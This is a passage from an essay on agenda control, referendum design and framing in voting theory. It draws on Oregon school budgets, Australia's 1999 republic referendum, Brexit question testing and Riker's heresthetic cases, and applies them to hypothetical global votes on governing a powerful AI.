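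The three AI policies from the earlier example show what the condition requires. A majority prefers the world assembly to national control, national control to the ten-year switch-off, and the switch-off to the world assembly. Suppose an agenda setter ranks the world assembly first, national control second and the switch-off last. They can improve on the switch-off by proposing national control, and on national control by proposing the world assembly, so the choice is manipulable. With two rounds, they get the world assembly even if the AI starts out switched off and a majority would rather leave it off than have the world assembly.

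An agenda setter who ranks the switch-off second cannot get a better outcome from the same default, because only national control can beat the switch-off and they like national control less. A majority cycle therefore makes the agenda setter a dictator only if it also suits their own ranking. The condition also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner that isn't the agenda setter's favorite, because no majority will vote to leave it for another final outcome.

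When the condition fails, the agenda setter can gain by committing to an agenda in advance. Ali and colleagues alter their four-policy example so that the agenda setter gets only x when making proposals in real time, but could get w by committing to propose w and then y. Voters would accept w to avoid y. Without the commitment, they know that the agenda setter would rather propose x than y in the second round, so they reject w and wait for x.

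With three or more issues, the condition almost always holds, at least when voters and the agenda setter judge policies by straight-line distance. From any policy other than the agenda setter's ideal, a small sideways step, at right angles to the direction of that ideal, barely changes the agenda setter's distance from it. If the ideal is 10 units away, a sideways step of 0.1 leaves it 10.0005 away, and a further step of 0.01 towards it reduces the distance to about 9.99. So if a majority wants to move sideways in any direction, the agenda setter can add a tiny step towards their own ideal and offer a policy that both they and the majority prefer to the current one.

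A majority will want to move sideways unless the voters balance around the policy as Plott's condition requires. With three issues, that balance requires the ideal points of the agenda setter and three voters to lie in one plane, which practically never happens by chance. With two issues, all sideways moves run along a single line, and the median voter on that line can keep the policy where it is. The condition then fails whenever the agenda setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. With one issue, if a policy lies between the agenda setter's ideal point and the median voter's, a majority will not replace it with one closer to the agenda setter's.

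An agenda setter who faces a one- or two-issue decision therefore has a reason to add issues to it. Ali and colleagues point out that an added issue can be one already settled exactly as the agenda setter wants. For example, the median voter is protected in a vote only on how much an AI may do unasked, but loses that protection if the organiser combines the vote with decisions on who may use the AI and who pays for it.

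According to the theorem, this works even if the voters agree closely with one another and the agenda setter wants something far from what any of them want. But it can take a very large number of rounds. However many rounds there are, the outcome is the end of a chain of policies in which each beats the one before it, so Feld and colleagues' limit still applies. A huge, evenly spread electorate is therefore as hard to move far when its voters are strategic as when they are sincere.

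Changing the parliamentary procedure does little to protect voters. Ali and colleagues compare the procedure in their example with others in which passing a proposal ends the debate at once, or in which the agenda setter can move to close the debate. If preferences and the voting rule stay the same, so does the outcome. A rule that includes the original default in the final vote protects voters while they consider a single bill, but the agenda setter can introduce another bill afterwards, and each bill then counts as one round.

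### Side payments

The agenda setter needs far fewer rounds if a proposal can also move money or other benefits from one voter to another. Suppose three voters get three dollars each by default, and an agenda setter with no vote wants all nine. The table shows the most the agenda setter can take at each step if every proposal must leave two voters a cent better off than in the previous row.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Agenda setter |
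|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Outcome with one round | 3.01 | 3.01 | 0.00 | 2.98 |
| Outcome with two rounds | 3.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.97 |
| Outcome with three rounds | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8.97 |

In each line, the agenda setter takes away one more voter's share and buys the votes of the two who are cheapest to please. Strategic voters can foresee this, but with three rounds left, rejecting the opening proposal only moves them to the two-round line. Voters 2 and 3 get almost nothing there, so they vote yes for a cent.

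Ali and colleagues prove that, for any number of voters n, if a proposal needs q votes to pass, the agenda setter gets everything within n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. That is three rounds for any requirement from a simple majority to two-thirds, whether the voters are a committee of nine or all of humanity. A 90 per cent requirement raises the number only to ten. Greenberg's thresholds do not help here, because each voter's payment is a separate issue, which raises the threshold to unanimity. Only a rule that gives somebody a veto prevents this.

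An agenda setter who can attach payments to a decision can manipulate any decision, whatever it was originally about. In the model's equilibrium, the agenda setter pays the voters nothing, because the possibility of paying some of them is enough to make the others give in. For a powerful AI, the payments could be shares of its income or working time. If a proposal bundled those shares with rules for the AI's conduct, the agenda setter could use the shares to decide the rules.

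The result depends on how people vote when they have no preference between two outcomes. Ali and colleagues assume that a voter settles the same tie the same way every time. They found that without this assumption, the money-dividing game has an equilibrium in which the agenda setter gets less.

### Who knows what, and who else can propose

Everyone in these models knows everyone else's preferences and can follow the reasoning to the end. A real agenda setter has to guess how people will vote, although an AI that drafts the options might guess better than a committee chair. The voters would need to be just as well informed, because voter 1 in the four-policy example backs y only after predicting two more proposals and two more votes.

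In that example, three sincere voters would also end up with w, through the same proposals, but a mixed group can do better. Suppose only voter 2 thinks ahead, while voters 1 and 3 are sincere. Once y is the default, the agenda setter needs voter 2's support to replace it with x, since voter 3 likes y best. Voter 2 knows that voters 1 and 3 would then replace x with w, so voter 2 refuses until the last round and only then votes for x. The agenda setter has to settle for x, voter 2's favourite. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when voters are partly strategic, but they suspect that it matters whether some voters are more strategic than others, as it does in this example.

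The models also give one person the sole right to propose. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) examines what happens if any voter can add an option. In one example, a group has a status quo, x, and a proposal, z, that would defeat it. A voter who likes x best adds a third option, y. The group votes on the latest additions first, so y defeats z and then loses to x, and the status quo stays in place.

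More generally, suppose the voting rule never picks an option if everyone prefers another one on the agenda. Dutta and colleagues found that open proposing then never leads to an outcome that everyone likes less than some other available policy. That rules out the result of the four-policy example, where the group adopted w although all three voters preferred z. If a Condorcet winner exists and the voting rule always picks it when it is on the agenda, somebody will propose it.

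Letting members take turns making proposals doesn't always prevent one of them from controlling the outcome. In *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006) modelled a legislature in which several members propose in sequence and each proposal that passes replaces the one before. If there is a Condorcet winner and enough members get a turn, the legislature chooses it. When members are dividing up money or local projects, no Condorcet winner exists, and under fairly weak conditions whoever proposes last is a dictator or close to one. In an earlier version, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) wrote that control of the final proposal in such cases gives as much power as control of the whole agenda.

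The advantage can also go to the first proposer rather than the last. In many models of bargaining, a proposal that passes takes effect immediately and ends the bargaining. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014) showed that, in a broad class of these models, the first proposer takes everything if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead. An assembly that rotated the right to propose among countries on a published timetable could therefore still give most of the power to one country. Which country would depend on whether a successful proposal ended the vote or became the new default.

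### Deadlines

The agenda setter's success in Ali and colleagues' model depends entirely on a known last round, when the agenda setter can make an offer that nobody can revisit. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2011) removes the fixed deadline, and this weakens the agenda setter. In this model, the agenda setter can keep reopening the matter, and the process normally ends only when no change remains that the agenda setter both wants and can get passed.

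Diermeier and Fong illustrate this with three legislators who divide ten dollars, the first of whom is the agenda setter and also has a vote. By default they get 3, 3 and 4. If the first proposal to pass were final, the agenda setter would propose 7, 3 and 0, and the second legislator would accept because they would lose nothing. If the agenda setter can make another proposal after one passes, the second legislator has to worry that the third, with nothing left to lose, would not oppose a proposal of 10, 0 and 0. The second legislator therefore rejects any plan that leaves the third with less than 3, and the outcome is 4, 3 and 3. As Diermeier and Fong put it, voters protect each other's benefits to protect their own bargaining position.

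The same thing happens in the four-policy example if there is no last round. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, and they know that if the group moves to x, the agenda setter will go on to w. So they move from z to y and refuse to go any further. With a deadline, the agenda setter could propose x in the last round, when it would be too late to continue to w.

When the list of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, Ali and colleagues show that extra rounds never hurt the agenda setter as long as there is a limit, but that an unlimited process never leaves them better off than a single round would. An agenda setter should therefore try to create a deadline where none exists. Ali and colleagues suggest manufacturing a crisis, or tying the decision to one that must be made by a certain date, such as raising a government's debt ceiling. The deadline need not be known from the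 start, and in problems with side payments, three rounds' notice is enough.

Some real committees decide without a final vote. Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, report that the European Union's Council of Ministers takes more than 80 per cent of its decisions this way, stopping when discussion stalls. In their model, several people may propose changes, and the committee adopts the current default once none of them can or will amend it. The committee can end up adopting only certain policies, which they call immovable.

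In open-ended bargaining, however, Anesi and Seidmann found cases in which a majority votes to change the default and everyone in that majority ends up worse off. They also found cases in which gaining the right to propose leaves a person worse off. Requiring a larger majority can even reduce the number of immovable policies, though one would expect the opposite.

Diermeier and Fong's result also has a loophole. If the agenda setter can choose proposals partly at random, the money-dividing game has equilibria in which a carefully designed sequence of proposals eventually gives the agenda setter all the money. Diermeier and Fong argue that these equilibria disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss a policy, which would give voters a say over the agenda as well as the proposals on it.

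Voters can take comfort from the open-ended models only to the extent that real decisions lack a deadline. Ali and colleagues think that deadlines are common, because a policy usually applies to a particular period. A legislature can revise next year's budget many times, but not after the year is over. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, for example, were due to expire in 2010, and Congress extended them to 2012 before that deadline.

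The same applies to an AI that takes instructions from humanity. Dahl wanted a democratic process that is never closed, and these models give voters a strategic reason to want one too. But even if people could always change the AI's rules for the future, the rules for any given year would have to be ready before it began. A vote on a permanent goal would impose a harder deadline. If an organiser announced that the AI would adopt its goal on a fixed date, with time for three more votes, this would create the conditions that suit an agenda setter best.

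## How much do the default and the wording of a single question decide?

Majority cycles and long series of votes make an agenda setter stronger, but even in a single yes-or-no vote on one issue, whoever writes the proposal can pull the outcome far from what the median voter wants. How far depends mainly on what happens if voters reject the proposal.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied budgets that residents approve by referendum. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a sum, and if a majority rejects it, spending falls back to a level that the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal assume the superintendent wants the largest possible budget, perhaps out of a sincere belief that the schools need it. Since there is only one issue, the median voter's favourite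 budget would normally beat any other in a head-to-head vote, but no such vote takes place because the superintendent alone decides what goes on the ballot.

The arithmetic is simplest if voters dislike a policy above their ideal as much as one equally far below it, which is a special case of Romer and Rosenthal's model. Let m be the median voter's ideal policy, q the default and s the agenda setter's ideal, with q below m and s above it. The median voter accepts any proposal no further from m than the default is. The highest such proposal is 2m − q, which is as far above m as q is below it. The agenda setter therefore gets the smaller of s and 2m − q.

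Suppose humanity votes on how many of 20 fields, such as transport or medicine, an AI may manage without asking first. The median voter wants 10 and the agenda setter wants all 20. If the default, which applies after a no vote, is 2 fields, the median voter will accept as many as 18, because 2 and 18 are equally far from 10. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) If the default is 8, the agenda setter can get only 12. With a default of 0 the agenda setter can get all 20, and with a default of 10 no increase can pass.

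Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may do better if officials can levy some tax without asking them. In the AI example, suppose the law allowed the AI 8 fields without a vote, instead of 2. The agenda setter would then win approval for 12 fields in the referendum instead of 18, and everyone whose ideal number is below 15 would be better off.

Another of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will agree to spend on a new one. If it is bad enough, they will approve a bridge so expensive that they would all have preferred a cheaper one. A department that also maintained the old bridge would therefore have a reason to neglect it.

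In the 1970s, members of the US Congress wanted to review federal programmes every five years as if each were starting from a budget of zero, mainly to get rid of programmes that had outlived their use. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the reform could strengthen the agencies running programmes that nobody wanted to lose, because a budget of zero would be a bad default.

The same problem could arise with AI, because an obvious safeguard is to make an AI's permissions lapse unless people vote to renew them. This works well while people can manage without the AI. But once hospitals and power grids depend on it, a lapse would be a disaster, and whoever drafted the renewal could attach almost anything to it. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter has to accept the legal default. If nobody has settled in advance what a very powerful AI does when humanity votes no, the people who draft the proposal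 may also choose that.

Thinking ahead does not help the median voter here, even if the organiser may propose again a few times after a defeat. A proposal of 18 fields will pass against a default of 2 on the last permitted vote, so the voter gains nothing by rejecting 18 earlier.

Someone other than the median voter can cast the deciding vote. Suppose three voters have ideals of 8, 10 and 12 fields, and the default is 2. The voter at 10 strongly dislikes excess and will accept no more than 14. The voter at 8 minds having too few fields much more than having too many and will accept up to 17, while the voter at 12 would accept all 20. The agenda setter proposes 17 and wins with the votes of the voters at 8 and 12. Romer and Rosenthal point out that an agenda setter therefore has a harder job than pleasing the median voter.

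### School budgets in Oregon

School districts in Oregon needed a referendum to spend more than a legal limit. The limit grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, so it had little to do with what the schools needed half a century later, and in many districts it was zero. If competition between proposals always led to the median voter's ideal, the limit should not have affected budgets, but districts with a low limit should have spent more if superintendents were using the default as a threat.

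*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analysed 111 school districts that voted on their budgets for 1971–72. The average first proposal was $957 per student. If voters rejected it, the average district could count on only $258 per student from local sources, plus state aid. In some Oregon districts, schools closed for several months after voters refused to approve a budget.

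Ladha and colleagues estimated that the threat became much stronger once the default fell below about $211 per student, which they interpreted as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it.

These figures depend on what voters believed the default was. State aid averaged $229 per student and would arrive whatever the result, but the estimates suggest that people voted as if it did not exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the line. Voters thought a no would be worse than it was, which helped the superintendents just as a worse default would have. An organiser who wants a yes on AI policy has the same reason to exaggerate the consequences of a no, for instance by suggesting that a more dangerous AI is certain to take over if this one does not get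 its permissions.

The simple model did less well in other respects. Above the $211 line, a default 10 per cent higher went with a proposal nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas the model predicted a lower one. Romer and Rosenthal had already argued that the effect could go either way if the agenda setter is unsure who will vote. They may be right, but a theory that allows both results is harder to refute.

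Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and four needed four. A superintendent who knew exactly what voters would accept would have won every referendum narrowly. The superintendents seem to have known roughly what they could get, but a small misjudgement could lose the vote. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 too much per student cut the expected yes vote in an average district from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent.

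Of the 42 superintendents who lost the first budget vote, 16 proposed the same sum again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent. All 42 eventually got a budget passed. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out for the later votes and that some opponents changed sides as the schools came closer to closing, which would mean the superintendents gained these votes without offering anything better.

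The best evidence comes from a later change in Oregon's law, because it altered the default itself. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters said no could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared this period with the earlier one and found that the "safety net" sharply limited the agenda setter's ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for large budgets.

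Other studies suggest that the agenda setter is less dominant. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that spending in Oregon referendums between 1981 and 1986 reflected both the characteristics of the median voter and the decisions of school boards and administrators. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York State and found that large districts behaved more like the budget-maximisers of the theory, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. If size made the difference, the agenda setter might have more power in a vote of all humanity, though such a vote would be very different from one in a New York school district.

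California changed a different rule in 2000, when its voters lowered the majority that a local school bond needs from two-thirds to 55 per cent. Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, examined more than 4,000 local elections and found that the change raised the average proposal by 59 per cent. Support for the bonds fell, but by less than the threshold had, and the amount that voters approved per resident more than doubled. School boards evidently used much of the extra room. In Grosz and Milton's model, uncertainty about how people will vote restrains an agenda setter.

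Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The theory requires an agenda setter with a monopoly and a default that everybody takes as given. Oregon's school referendums came unusually close to these conditions. I expect most national referendums to be further from them, since parties and campaigners argue about what a no vote would mean.

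### Australia's missing option

In November 1999 Australians voted on whether to replace the British Queen with a president. *Elite division and voter confusion* (Higley and McAllister, 2002) reports that throughout 1997 and 1998 about half of voters favoured a republic and about one-third favoured the monarchy. But the republic lost by 54.9 to 45.1 per cent, and no state voted yes. Turnout was 95.1 per cent, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Key results*, so low turnout does not explain the loss.

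Australia's prime minister, John Howard, opposed a republic but led a party that was divided over it. He promised to call a convention and, if it clearly backed one model of a republic, to put that model to a referendum. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 Referendum Report and Statistics*, voters elected half of the 152 delegates by post and the government appointed the rest. The delegates considered a president elected directly by the people, one appointed by a special council, and one chosen by Parliament.

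Polls showed that the public preferred direct election, but its supporters at the convention were few and divided, and their models were eliminated in the early rounds. The main republican group argued that an elected president would become a rival to the prime minister, and that the constitutional changes needed to prevent this would cause the whole idea to fail. The convention voted 73 to 57, with 22 abstentions, to recommend a president approved by two-thirds of Parliament. So fewer than half of the delegates voted for the only republic that Australians would be offered. In March 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia split on monarchy* put public support for this model at 41 per cent.

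Opponents took advantage of this by calling the proposal a "politicians' republic" and telling people who wanted to elect their president to vote no. Two prominent republicans who favoured direct election sat on the official No committee.

A survey of voters just after the referendum shows how well the argument worked. Asked for their first choice, 55 per cent wanted a directly elected president, 21 per cent wanted one chosen by Parliament and 24 per cent wanted to keep the Queen. Higley and McAllister calculate that 26 per cent of all voters preferred direct election but voted yes, while 22 per cent wanted a republic but voted no because they could not accept the one proposed. Monarchists made up slightly less than half of the No vote.

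Pyke, in *Conservative voters are surprisingly direct*, used the same survey to work out how people would have voted on each model if they had followed their stated rankings. Against the monarchy, a president chosen by Parliament would have got 45.1 per cent, the same as the real result, and a directly elected president would have got 69.0 per cent. More than half of those surveyed ranked direct election first, so it would have beaten both rivals head-to-head. The survey suggests that direct election was the Condorcet winner in Australia, with no majority cycle, but it was not on the ballot.

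The 69 per cent is probably too high, because direct election never faced a hostile campaign and support for a republic in general had fallen steadily during 1999 as people argued about the details. Other things influenced the vote too. Higley and McAllister found that feelings about the link with Britain were the most consistent predictor of how people voted, and that republicans who voted No tended to know less about the constitution and to distrust politicians. McAllister (2001), in *Elections without cues*, adds that holding the vote alongside one on an unpopular new preamble to the constitution reduced the Yes vote.

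No single agenda setter planned the result. Howard decided that voters would choose between the monarchy and one republican model, but republicans at the convention picked the model, and they misjudged what their own side would accept. Unlike Oregon's superintendents, who could threaten to close the schools, the Australian republicans had no threat to make, because a no vote would change nothing. More than a fifth of voters preferred the status quo to a republic they disliked.

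A different sequence of votes might have kept the republicans together. Years later the law professor Jeremy Gans suggested, as Inside Story reported, that the constitution could provide for a president chosen by Parliament and for a second referendum on direct election. A supporter of direct election could then vote yes in the first referendum and still seek it in the second.

### Options, defaults and descriptions

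Framing a question is different from changing what voters can choose or what happens if they refuse, though people often say an organiser who made those changes "framed the question". The 20-field example shows the difference. The agenda setter has proposed 18 fields, the default is 2, and the median voter's ideal is 10.

| What the organiser changes | What voters face | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 fields, or 2 if they say no | 18 |
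| The options | 18 fields or 10 fields, or 2 if they reject both | 10 |
| The default | 18 fields, or 8 if they say no | 8 |
| The description | The AI must ask first in 2 fields, or in 18 if they say no | 18, if voters notice that nothing has changed |

A voter who fully understands a choice still has good reason to vote differently if the options or the default change, but not if the same choice is only described differently. When a new description changes the result anyway, psychologists call it a framing effect. Better information or more careful reading might correct that effect, but careful reading could not have put the option of a directly elected president on the Australian ballot.

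Australians also argued about how the question described the proposal. Howard's original question asked about a president appointed by two-thirds of Parliament and did not mention the Queen. Republicans complained that it would make people think only of politicians choosing a president. Howard's cabinet was split and his government lacked a Senate majority, so he gave way and changed the wording without changing the proposal or the default. The version that the Prime Minister's Office (1999) announced in August described a republic "with the Queen and Governor-General being replaced by a President".

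Nobody can say how many votes the wording changed, because only one version reached the ballot. Some 43 per cent of voters said in the survey that they had made up their minds long before, and the wording is unlikely to have moved them. But the national count would have been reversed if one voter in twenty had switched, so the republicans were right to care about the wording.

A description can also mislead people about the default, as in Oregon, where voters overlooked the state aid. The ballot statement "if this proposal fails, the AI's current permissions will end" may be accurate but omit that the government can renew them the next day.

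### The disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of a framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme.

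Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, but the majority preference reversed. If the students had been voting on a real policy, whoever wrote the question would have decided the result.

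The effect is real but usually smaller than this. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for the Many Labs project and found an effect roughly half the original size. In 1998, Anton Kühberger combined 136 studies of similar problems and found a small to moderate effect on average.

Researchers also disagree about whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. David Mandel pointed out in 2014 that "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400, and that many people read it as "at least 200". In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin removed the ambiguity in another way and still found an effect. The dispute is a warning to ballot drafters that voters may read different meanings into sentences the drafters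 consider equivalent.

The students in these experiments each read one description alone and answered at once. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman tested conditions more like those of politics. Some participants read one description, as in the original experiment, while others then also read the opposite one. A third set discussed the problem in small groups, whose members had read either the same version or different ones.

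Framing effects appeared among people who saw only one version of the description. They largely vanished among people who had seen both versions or had talked to people who saw the other one. Discussion reduced the effects less when everyone in the group had started from the same version, particularly for people with less of the relevant expertise.

That suggests a ballot paper's wording matters less after a long campaign in which both sides have described the choice in their own terms. It probably matters more when people first see the question on a screen and answer in a minute or two. A vote of all humanity on an AI's instructions could resemble either case, depending on whether anybody has the money and freedom to campaign against the official description in every country.

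### How Britain tested a question

The British Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, checks the wording of referendum questions before Parliament settles it. The Commission interviews members of the public, alone and in small groups, and asks campaigners and plain-language experts for their opinions.

In 2013 the Electoral Commission examined a proposed question that asked whether the United Kingdom should "be a member of the European Union". The wording obscured the default. Some of the people the Commission interviewed did not know that the country was already a member, and so could misunderstand which answer meant change. The government's 2015 bill addressed this by asking, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no.

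People understood the new question, but the Commission found that some thought it favoured staying, since it mentioned only that option and made it the "yes" answer. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with full answers for remaining and leaving. Parliament agreed, and in June 2016, 51.9 per cent voted to leave.

Interviews are good at revealing confusion and suspicion, but they do not measure how many votes a phrase would shift. That would take an experiment in which large random samples answered different versions of the question, and the campaign might still erase any difference the experiment found. We therefore do not know whether the change of wording affected the result.

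The Commission's role was also limited to assessing whether voters could understand the question. Parliament chose the options, and "leave" could mean anything from staying in the European single market to cutting almost all formal ties. In March 2019, almost three years after the referendum, the House of Commons voted on eight possible ways forward and rejected all of them.

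## Can a losing side win by changing what the vote is about?

The superintendents in Oregon and the convention delegates in Australia had an official right to write the proposal. A politician without that right who is about to lose a vote can sometimes still win by bringing a second issue into the debate. *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Epstein and Shvetsova 2002) notes that William Riker spent the last ten years of his career studying how apparent losers do this. Riker came to think such manoeuvres were so common that no vote could reveal "the will of the people". Other scholars have since re-examined his historical examples and counted how often majority cycles occur. Most of the examples now look much weaker, but part of his conclusion has survived.

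### How heresthetic differs from persuasion

Persuasion changes what voters want. Heresthetic leaves their wants alone and rearranges the choice, so that even people who dislike the result are "compelled by the structure of the situation" to support it. Riker wrote this in a passage quoted by Körösényi (2010), in *Stuck in Escher's staircase*. It takes three main forms:

- Agenda control usually requires an official position.
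- Strategic voting is open to anyone with a vote.
- Adding or removing an issue changes what the choice is about, and it requires only a hearing.

Körösényi counts five forms, listing new options and changes of voting procedure separately. But according to Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, Riker admitted that a new option and a new issue are hard to tell apart in practice. Nurmi also explains that Riker expected losers to keep trying because people who lose in politics have to live under a policy they hate, whereas those who lose in a market miss a private benefit.

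One of Riker's favourite examples was Warren Magnuson, a US senator from Washington State. The federal government wanted to ship nerve gas from the Japanese island of Okinawa through his state, and everyone expected the Senate to agree. A warning about local dangers would have persuaded few senators from other states. Magnuson argued instead that the President had violated the Constitution by making an agreement with Japan without first asking the Senate. The Senate then voted to block the shipment.

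Riker thought Magnuson had changed the choice before the senators but not their preferences. Körösényi doubts this, because a new way of judging an issue can change which option a person prefers. Perhaps the senators had always cared more about their constitutional rights than about nerve gas, and Magnuson only showed them that the vote involved both. Nobody recorded how they ranked the options beforehand, so the case does not show which view is right. It differs from a framing effect because Magnuson did more than describe the same consequences in different words.

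### Splitting a majority of sixty

Suppose 100 delegates must decide who instructs a very powerful AI, and everyone's ranking of the options is known. By default, each country will instruct the AI within its own territory. The motion is to set up a world assembly in which every country has one vote, and 60 delegates prefer this to national control. One of the 40 opponents then proposes an amendment to weight each country's vote by its population.

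| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 from populous countries | Assembly, votes by population | Assembly, one vote each | National control |
| 25 from small countries | Assembly, one vote each | National control | Assembly, votes by population |
| 40 opponents of any assembly | National control | Assembly, votes by population | Assembly, one vote each |

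Parliaments usually vote on an amendment first and then on the amended motion. If the delegates vote sincerely, the amendment passes by 75 to 25, because the opponents vote with the populous countries. The amended motion then loses to national control by 65 to 35, because the small countries would rather have no assembly than one run by their largest neighbours. The opponents started with only 40 votes and got the outcome they wanted without changing anyone's mind.

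The amendment worked because it created a majority cycle. The original assembly beats national control, the population-based assembly beats the original one, and national control beats the population-based assembly.

The 35 delegates from populous countries could have prevented this by voting against an amendment they liked. The amendment would then have failed 60 to 40, and the original motion would have passed. But they would have had to explain at home why they had voted to give their own citizens less influence. That is often harder than explaining a defeat, which may be why strategic voters do not always use this defence, though in theory they could.

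Opponents can also win this way without a cycle. Suppose the 40 opponents prefer one vote per country to votes by population, if there has to be an assembly. The original motion now beats both alternatives, so it is the Condorcet winner. The opponents can still vote insincerely for the amendment to make the motion unacceptable to the small countries, and the counts will again be 75 to 25 and 65 to 35. Political scientists call such an amendment a killer amendment. Someone who read only the official record could not tell whether the opponents had exploited a cycle or defeated an option that would have beaten each alternative in a sincere vote.

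### Depew's rider

Riker found this pattern in the long fight over how Americans choose their senators. State legislatures chose them until 1913. By 1902 the House of Representatives had approved a constitutional amendment several times to let the people elect senators directly, but the Senate had not. Chauncey Depew, a Republican senator from New York, then proposed a rider (an extra clause) that would give the federal government power over voting rights in Senate elections.

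Southern Democrats generally supported direct election. But southern states were keeping most of their Black citizens from voting, and southern senators preferred the old system to interference by federal officials. Northern Republicans who wanted the reform could not comfortably vote against voting rights. In Riker's account, Depew used the rider to create a cycle like the one in the assembly example that stopped the Senate from acting for nine years.

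The political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined this and Riker's other cases in *Democracy Defended* (Mackie, 2003). The chapter *Assuming irrational actors* (Mackie, 2003) concludes that there was no cycle in 1911, and therefore none in 1902, and lists 11 errors of fact and interpretation in Riker's story. Mackie's simpler explanation is that early in 1911 neither version of the reform had the two-thirds of votes a constitutional amendment needs, and that the Senate passed the reform later that year because newly elected senators were in favour.

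The records of 1911 are easy to misread because the House had by then attached a rider of the opposite kind, which gave state legislatures complete control over Senate elections. The National Archives' page *House Joint Resolution 39, May 1, 1911* calls it the "race rider" and explains that it was meant to bar federal intervention against racial discrimination. Senator Joseph Bristow of Kansas proposed a substitute without the rider, and the Senate adopted it on a close vote, according to the National Archives' *Substitute Amendment to House Joint Resolution 39, May 15, 1911*. The House accepted the change more than a year later.

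In February 1911, senators voted 54 to 33 for direct election, four votes short of the required two-thirds. In a cycle, a majority would have preferred the old system to that version of the reform, but here a large majority preferred the reform. The Senate also had easier ways to delay. In May 1908, after 27 states had asked Congress for the change, it voted 33 to 20 to send a direct-election resolution to a committee. Depew voted with the majority. He may well have meant his rider to split the reformers, but the Senate could stop the proposal in committee without a cycle.

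Mackie's inference from 1911 back to 1902 is weaker, because many senators had changed in between. But Riker's claim that the cycle lasted until 1911 is hard to defend.

### Lincoln's question at Freeport

Riker's most ambitious case was about slavery. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott* that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. The ruling embarrassed Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, who wanted the settlers in each territory to decide for themselves. Abraham Lincoln ran against him in 1858. In their debate at Freeport on 27 August, Lincoln asked whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood.

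The National Park Service, in *The Freeport Doctrine*, describes this as painting Douglas into a corner. If Douglas said no, he would abandon his own policy and perhaps lose Illinois. If he said yes, he would anger the southern Democrats, whose support he needed to become president in 1860. Douglas said yes, arguing that settlers could keep slavery out by refusing to pass the local laws that protected it.

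Douglas kept his Senate seat. According to the history site House Divided, his answer further alienated southern Democrats and encouraged them to demand a federal law protecting slavery in the territories. The Democrats split over this demand in 1860 and ran two candidates, Douglas and John Breckinridge. John Bell ran for a new party that tried to avoid the slavery question. Lincoln beat all three to win the presidency with about 40 per cent of the vote.

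Riker saw Freeport as one move in a campaign that had lasted decades. Mackie summarises his account in the chapter *Unmanipulating the manipulation*. The Democrats had won elections by fighting over economics, and had removed slavery as an issue in national politics through the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which drew a line across the western territories between slave and free land. Their northern opponents needed an issue that would divide the Democrats, and in 1846 they tried to bring slavery back into national politics with the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban it from land taken from Mexico. Riker considered Lincoln's election their last and most successful attempt.

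Lincoln's question may not have mattered so much. *Freeport, August 27, 1858*, on the history site Mr. Lincoln and Freedom, cites one biographer who calls the question the boldest stroke of the contest and another, Benjamin Thomas, who doubts the legend that it was a masterly trap. Douglas said at Freeport that Lincoln had already heard him give the same answer "a hundred times". Douglas had also broken with southern Democrats months earlier over a pro-slavery constitution for Kansas. The site quotes a contemporary who said that Lincoln never told anyone his plans, so we can't be sure what he intended.

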